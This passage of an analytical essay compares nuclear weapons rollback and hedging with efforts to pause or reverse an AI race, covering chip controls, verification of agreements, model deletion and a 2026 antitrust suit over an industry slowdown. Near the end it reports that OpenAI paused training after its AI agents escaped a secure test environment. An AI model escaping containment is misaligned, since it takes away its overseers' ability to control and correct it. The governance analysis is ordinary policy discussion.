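Libya is a clear case of rollback. In December 2003 it announced that it would give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. It admitted that during the 1990s it had obtained materials, equipment and weapon design documents from the network of the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan. Jo and Gartzke, relying on a book published in 1990, had recorded the programme as ending in the late 1980s. They missed more than a decade of weapons work, which illustrates the secrecy problem Levite had described.

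The case fits Mehta's argument fairly well, since Libya had a failing programme, wanted relief from sanctions and had reason to fear an attack after the invasion of Iraq. Its motives remain disputed. The political scientist Etel Solingen plays down security as a reason for the programme, partly because Libya's leaders said, when they gave it up, that they had no security problem. Müller and Schmidt reply that Libya moved from occasional attempts to buy a bomb to a serious programme while it was under intense American military pressure in the 1980s. They think the leaders later said they had no security problem in order to justify a sudden change of course to their own supporters.

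North Korea, by contrast, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in March 1993, after inspectors caught it hiding work on plutonium, but suspended the decision in June, just before it took effect. According to the former US official Christopher Ford, it completed its withdrawal in January 2003, after American officials confronted it with evidence of secret uranium enrichment. It has since tested nuclear weapons several times and built intercontinental missiles.

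The suspension delayed the program by nearly ten years, which should have been valuable according to Levite's advice. But the regime survived, still feared the United States, and used the time to open a second route to fissile material. Levite and Dalton suggest that its leader, Kim Jong Il, saw little difference in cost and risk between staying at the threshold and having the bomb. If so, delay was unlikely to lead to reversal.

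Iran is the longest test of whether a state can stay between building nuclear weapons and giving up the option. It halted most of its weapons work in 2003, and for more than twenty years afterwards its capability grew without it building a bomb. It eventually enriched uranium to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade, and accumulated enough of it for several weapons. According to the head of the IAEA, no other state without nuclear weapons was enriching to that level. In February 2024 Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, compared the programme to a car whose engine and gearbox had been made.

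Israel hesitated for years over whether to attack Iran's nuclear programme, and held back long after Iran had crossed the red line that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu publicly drew at 20 per cent enrichment in 2012. It struck in June 2025, apparently because it had concluded that Iran was moving beyond the nuclear threshold. The United States also bombed Iranian nuclear sites that month. In February 2026, Israel and the United States began a much broader war against Iran.

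As of July 2026, Iran had not built a weapon. Its officials said they would keep their nuclear gains but go no further. Levite and Dalton think Iran could still stay at the threshold of a weapon, build a bomb or retreat. They accurately count it as halted "to date", but this is not yet a reversal in Levite's sense. Bombing can destroy centrifuges without changing a government's aims, and may strengthen those aims. Iran's leaders could reasonably conclude that stopping short of a bomb left them open to attack, especially when they compare North Korea with Libya, where rebels with NATO air support overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011.

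Iran's experience is evidence against the idea that a state can safely stop at hedging. Iran's hedging was stable for a long time, and diplomacy had two decades to work. But as Iran's breakout time shrank, its enemies had less time to react if they misjudged its intentions, and so more reason to attack first.

### Renewed interest among American allies

Several American allies are now discussing nuclear options, largely because they doubt the United States will keep protecting them. Levite and Dalton cite the Polish president, Karol Nawrocki, who called for a security strategy "based on nuclear potential", and many South Korean politicians who want what they call nuclear latency. These politicians want the ability to build weapons, so the correct term under Levite and Dalton's definitions is hedging. Japan is reviewing its long-standing non-nuclear principles, though its prime minister met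 opposition at home after announcing the review in 2025. In June 2026 Finland's parliament removed a categorical ban on nuclear weapons from its nuclear energy law.

None of this amounts to a weapons programme. A country can drop a legal ban to host or transport an ally's weapons, and Nawrocki's phrase could cover several policies short of a Polish bomb. Still, these developments are what one would expect from Levite's original argument. If American guarantees helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states low, interest in the bomb should rise when allies stop trusting those guarantees.

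Technology may also let a state that changes course move toward nuclear weapons faster than it could have in the 1970s. Centrifuges have made enrichment cheaper and easier to hide, and missiles that could carry a warhead are more widely available. South Korea lacks the permission for enrichment and reprocessing that the United States gave Japan in 1988, so its requests for the same technology are sensitive in Washington.

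Some of the talk about nuclear weapons is probably bargaining. Levite and Dalton believe that Italy drew American attention to its joint weapons project with France and West Germany in the 1950s, and that it was rewarded for dropping out with a part in NATO's arrangements for sharing American nuclear weapons. A South Korean politician who calls for nuclear latency today may likewise be hoping for a firmer American promise to defend the South.

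## What the nuclear record implies for slowing or unwinding AI races

People who want to slow the race to build more capable AI have looked to nuclear history for evidence that governments can hold back. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, lists promising technologies that governments or inventors delayed, abandoned or never built. Nuclear weapons are a leading example. Maas writes that most of the 31 to 38 or so nuclear weapons programmes "undertaken or considered" ended in abandonment. That count includes programmes that were only considered, and among states that actually launched one, only about half have no weapons today. Maas said in an online comment that the whole survey had about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed much more study.

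Maas's essay does not mention Levite. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and its reference list includes nothing by Levite. Many of those works discuss the failed Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, the IAEA or arms control treaties. AI governance researchers have paid more attention to how great powers tried to control nuclear weapons together than to why individual states reversed their nuclear weapons programs.

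Levite's article is about nuclear weapons, and any application of it to AI is an inference he did not make. He warned in 2019 that studying reversal requires considerable care and good primary data. Private companies hold much of the equivalent record for AI.

### The case for the precedent

The nuclear record shows that states do not always build a powerful weapon when they can. Maas thinks people underrate cases of restraint because unbuilt technologies are easy to forget and abandoned ones are easy to dismiss afterwards as unworkable. South Africa's program cannot be dismissed this way, because the bombs it gave up worked.

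A more careful argument for racing treats it as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this argument before criticising it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, would match the best humans at every cognitive task. Suppose two states each get 3 points if neither races to build it and 2 points if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each state then scores higher by racing, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither raced than if both did.

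Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing raises the risk of catastrophe even for the winner, and that when one state races, its rival becomes more likely to race too. They accept that racing may make sense if the opponent is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible. The nuclear cases give their argument some support. South Korea and Taiwan had dangerous neighbours, yet both stopped pursuing nuclear weapons when the wider consequences of continuing became too serious.

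The history of nuclear hedging suggests that an AI slowdown could begin without a public promise to stop for good. A company could postpone a training run for more safety tests without saying that it had left the race, and a government could require such tests without calling them a pause. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes reaching a full halt in stages, starting with transparency measures. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

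Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, wants governments to keep the option to stop AI development. They would do this by tracking AI chips and keeping chip production concentrated in a few places. The approach resembles nuclear hedging, except that a nuclear hedger keeps the option to build. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call this capacity, once complete, an "Off Switch". Both works come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an eventual halt, but a government could want the switch without having decided to use it.

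Delay could also be valuable in itself, as Levite argued for nuclear weapons. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a pause in which two countries stop improving their AI but continue safety research. The chance of a global catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race and 7 per cent if both first pause for two years. Both figures come from an invented scenario in which the first country to finish ends the danger from both programmes. If the slower country instead carries on to the end, the same pause leaves the risk at 79 per cent, because that country learns less about safety and remains dangerous.

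### Leaders and followers

Most states that reversed their nuclear weapons programs were well behind the nuclear leaders. None of the first five nuclear powers has given up its weapons, and South Africa, the only state to dismantle all the bombs it had built, had six. In AI, the United States and China matter most. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A halt by either country would have no close parallel among the nuclear reversals.

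The leading nuclear powers accepted limits on their weapons even though they never disarmed. Maas notes that concerns about risk and treaty commitments led the United States to forgo several exotic weapons, including nuclear-powered cruise missiles and some space-based missile defences. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union allowed intrusive inspections despite deep distrust. These examples support the case for an agreed ceiling on AI more than the case for a leading country to leave the race. Cases of nuclear reversal may be more useful for thinking about smaller states that are deciding whether to build frontier AI at all.

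The leader in an AI race could also pause alone for a while. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Gan puts the time at 12 months for a rival that starts six months behind, because a follower that learns by copying slows down as less remains to copy. Both periods are short compared with the years that Sweden or Taiwan took to end their nuclear weapons programs.

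### Chips, weights and civilian use

Governments could slow the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling fissile material. An AI system, however, consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone can copy these once they are public. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

Chips are a closer match for uranium. Barnett estimates that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 of them, and a handful of factories make nearly all the most advanced ones. Mauricio Baker argues in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) that, with preparation, chip-based checks would mostly face problems that nuclear arms control has already solved.

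This reply is strong for training but weak for what comes after. A finished model can run on a few chips, so an inspector who finds every large data centre may still miss a copy in use. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed for training. Barnett cites estimates that the compute (processing power) needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lowest rate, a job that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 400 in five years. Physics largely fixes how much uranium a bomb needs, so nuclear inspectors never faced a similar decline.

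A country that gave up the bomb could keep its nuclear power stations. Giving up military AI while keeping its civilian uses may be harder, because the same general-purpose model may help a business write software and help an army attack computer networks.

The line between civilian and military nuclear technology was never clear either, and AI negotiators could limit the amount of computation used in training instead of its purpose, as Scher and colleagues propose. They would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those above 10²², while leaving existing models in use and exempting narrow systems such as self-driving cars. But DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times the proposed limit to train. States would find this limit harder to accept than renouncing the bomb, which took away little of the civilian value of nuclear energy. They would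 keep the AI they have but give up much of what they expect to gain from better models.

### The missing patron

South Korea and Taiwan stopped their nuclear weapons programs largely because the United States, which protected them, insisted. No state has comparable leverage over the United States, whose president wants to win the AI race. Donald Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

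Washington could still press other countries to hold back, as it did with nuclear weapons. Barnett suggests that the United States and China could make an agreement and then each bring in its allies, and control over the supply of chips would help them persuade others. The United States and China would have to put pressure on each other. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so American policy may still affect what it does.

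Some analysts would rely on threats. Hatz describes one such proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals' ability to attack each other's AI infrastructure deters each of them from seeking dominance. Barnett and Scher consider the risk of war high in such a world. The attacks on Iran give another reason for caution, because they damaged its nuclear sites without settling whether its leaders still wanted a bomb.

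Sweden offers a more hopeful precedent, because domestic objections were probably the main reason it ended its programme. A leading AI power could likewise stop because its own voters or officials came to fear the technology. Maas is cautious about this route. Past restraint often involved technologies that were slow to develop and earned nothing along the way, were controlled by one institution, or were unpopular with the public. Maas thinks these conditions are weaker or absent for AI.

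### How quickly a paused race could resume

Mattiacci and Jones found that nuclear capability makes it easier for a state both to stop pursuing nuclear weapons and to start again. In AI, restarting could become faster during a pause if compute keeps growing. As a hypothetical example, suppose that with today's compute a country would need 12 months to catch up with a paused rival. If compute grows fourfold during the pause, and progress speeds up in proportion, catching up would take 12 ÷ 4 = 3 months.

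Gan's model suggests that this simple calculation exaggerates the effect. It assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, so four times the compute only doubles the pace, and 12 months become 6. The full model gives even longer times because compute doubles every six months in it, so a fourfold increase takes a year.

| Assumption | Start of pause | After compute grows fourfold |
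| --- | --- | --- |
| Progress rises in proportion to compute | 12 months | 3 months |
| Progress rises with the square root of compute | 12 months | 6 months |
| The same, but compute also keeps growing during the catch-up | 12 months | 7.0 months |
| The same, but the follower also copies the leader | 12 months | 8.6 months |

The third result exceeds six months because the original 12 months already included some growth in compute. The fourth is higher still because much of the follower's progress comes from copying, and in the model, extra chips do not speed up copying. After two years of pause, the follower needs 5.7 months.

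A threshold state, in Levite and Dalton's sense, could make a nuclear device within three to six months. On Gan's assumptions, a paused AI follower would at first need much longer than that to catch up with its rival's best model, but the time needed would fall within that range in the second year. The comparison is loose, because matching a leading model is a different task from making a first crude weapon. Still, Iran before 2025 moved closer to a forbidden capability without taking the final step, and a paused AI power could do the same just by installing chips that the agreement allows.

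An agreement costs more to police when warning times are shorter. In Gan's main example, each country will pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating only while the follower needs at least 6.9 months to catch up, which is no longer the case after about 19 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts nearly 32 months, and if it costs twice as much, the countries never sign. The minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating would catch a cheat in time in only 32 per cent of cases. Gan chose the values behind these results for illustration, so the direction of the effect is more credible than the timings.

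Closely matched rivals have less time. A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind catches up in 4.4 months from the very start of the pause. This is a serious problem for a US-China agreement if the two countries' resources converge.

Negotiators could limit the growth of compute itself. Scher and colleagues estimate that if countries decommissioned their AI chips and the factories that supply them, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They nevertheless propose leaving the chips in place under inspection, so that people can continue to use existing AI. This makes the agreement easier to accept but also easier to leave, much like letting a country that has stopped seeking nuclear weapons keep its enrichment plant.

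An agreement would also need rules for ending. Finke examined treaties including the NPT, START and the Paris Agreement, and found none that set conditions for the whole treaty to lapse once it had achieved its purpose. Most of their rules on ending concern members that want to leave early. Finke suggests four months' notice for an AI agreement, based on the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far. That is close to the NPT's three months, which did not stop North Korea from leaving.

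### What rollback would mean for AI

The closest AI equivalents to nuclear rollback would be deleting a system, removing its dangerous abilities or dismantling the data centres that train and run it.

A developer can easily delete an AI model, but proving that no copies remain is very hard. A state that takes a bomb apart still has the uranium, which inspectors can weigh and guard, whereas a deleted model leaves nothing to count. Barnett explains that developers spread many copies of a model across different chips during training and save earlier versions. Even a complete training log would not prove that every copy was gone, because someone might have extracted the weights from the hardware, which would be easiest for the developer. Barnett concludes that verifiable deletion is an unsolved problem, and that a developer who had deleted everything might be unable to convince a rival.

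Another approach would keep the model but train it to lose dangerous knowledge, such as how to design biological weapons. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses this technique, called unlearning, and suggests that inspectors could check it by repeating part of the computation. It calls current methods insufficient and warns that they may never work well on advanced systems, where dangerous and harmless knowledge overlap.

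Data centres are much easier to inspect. Scher and colleagues would ban anyone from keeping more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, outside monitored sites. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, states could disconnect their chips and let inspectors from rival countries confirm that the power was off. This would be a fairly convincing form of rollback, but it would also shut down ordinary AI services that people rely on.

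Barnett also sorts possible obstacles to restraint by how easily governments could undo them. A state's refusal to accept inspections is reversible, the spread of untracked chips is difficult to reverse, and the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model is almost impossible to undo. Nuclear reversals mostly followed political changes, and the political obstacles on this list are also the ones that can still change. But a government that changed its mind after a dangerous model had spread might not be able to reverse course the way South Africa did after building its bombs.

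### The slowdown debate of 2026

Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September 2026 urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down for the sake of safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. In July, senior employees of several leading laboratories had signed a statement that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

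On 18 September, four subscribers to chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI sued the companies in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down together, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. The complaint centres on the phrase "pace the frontier", which Law360 quotes in its headline, *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself and, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they accept that companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation.

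The suit challenges the kind of restraint that the companies' employees had said they needed. A company fears losing ground if it stops alone, but it risks breaking antitrust law if it agrees with its competitors to stop together. Governments negotiating over nuclear weapons never faced this problem, because antitrust law does not apply to dealings between states. Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the US government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them.

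Companies can still take smaller steps alone. Fortune reported on 26 September that OpenAI was pausing training for the second time, after its AI agents again escaped from a secure test environment. In nuclear terms this is restraint, well short of reversal, because OpenAI was responding to an accident and did not renounce its aim of building more capable systems. The chief executives' statements are even weaker evidence of reversal, because a company can support a general slowdown without slowing down itself.
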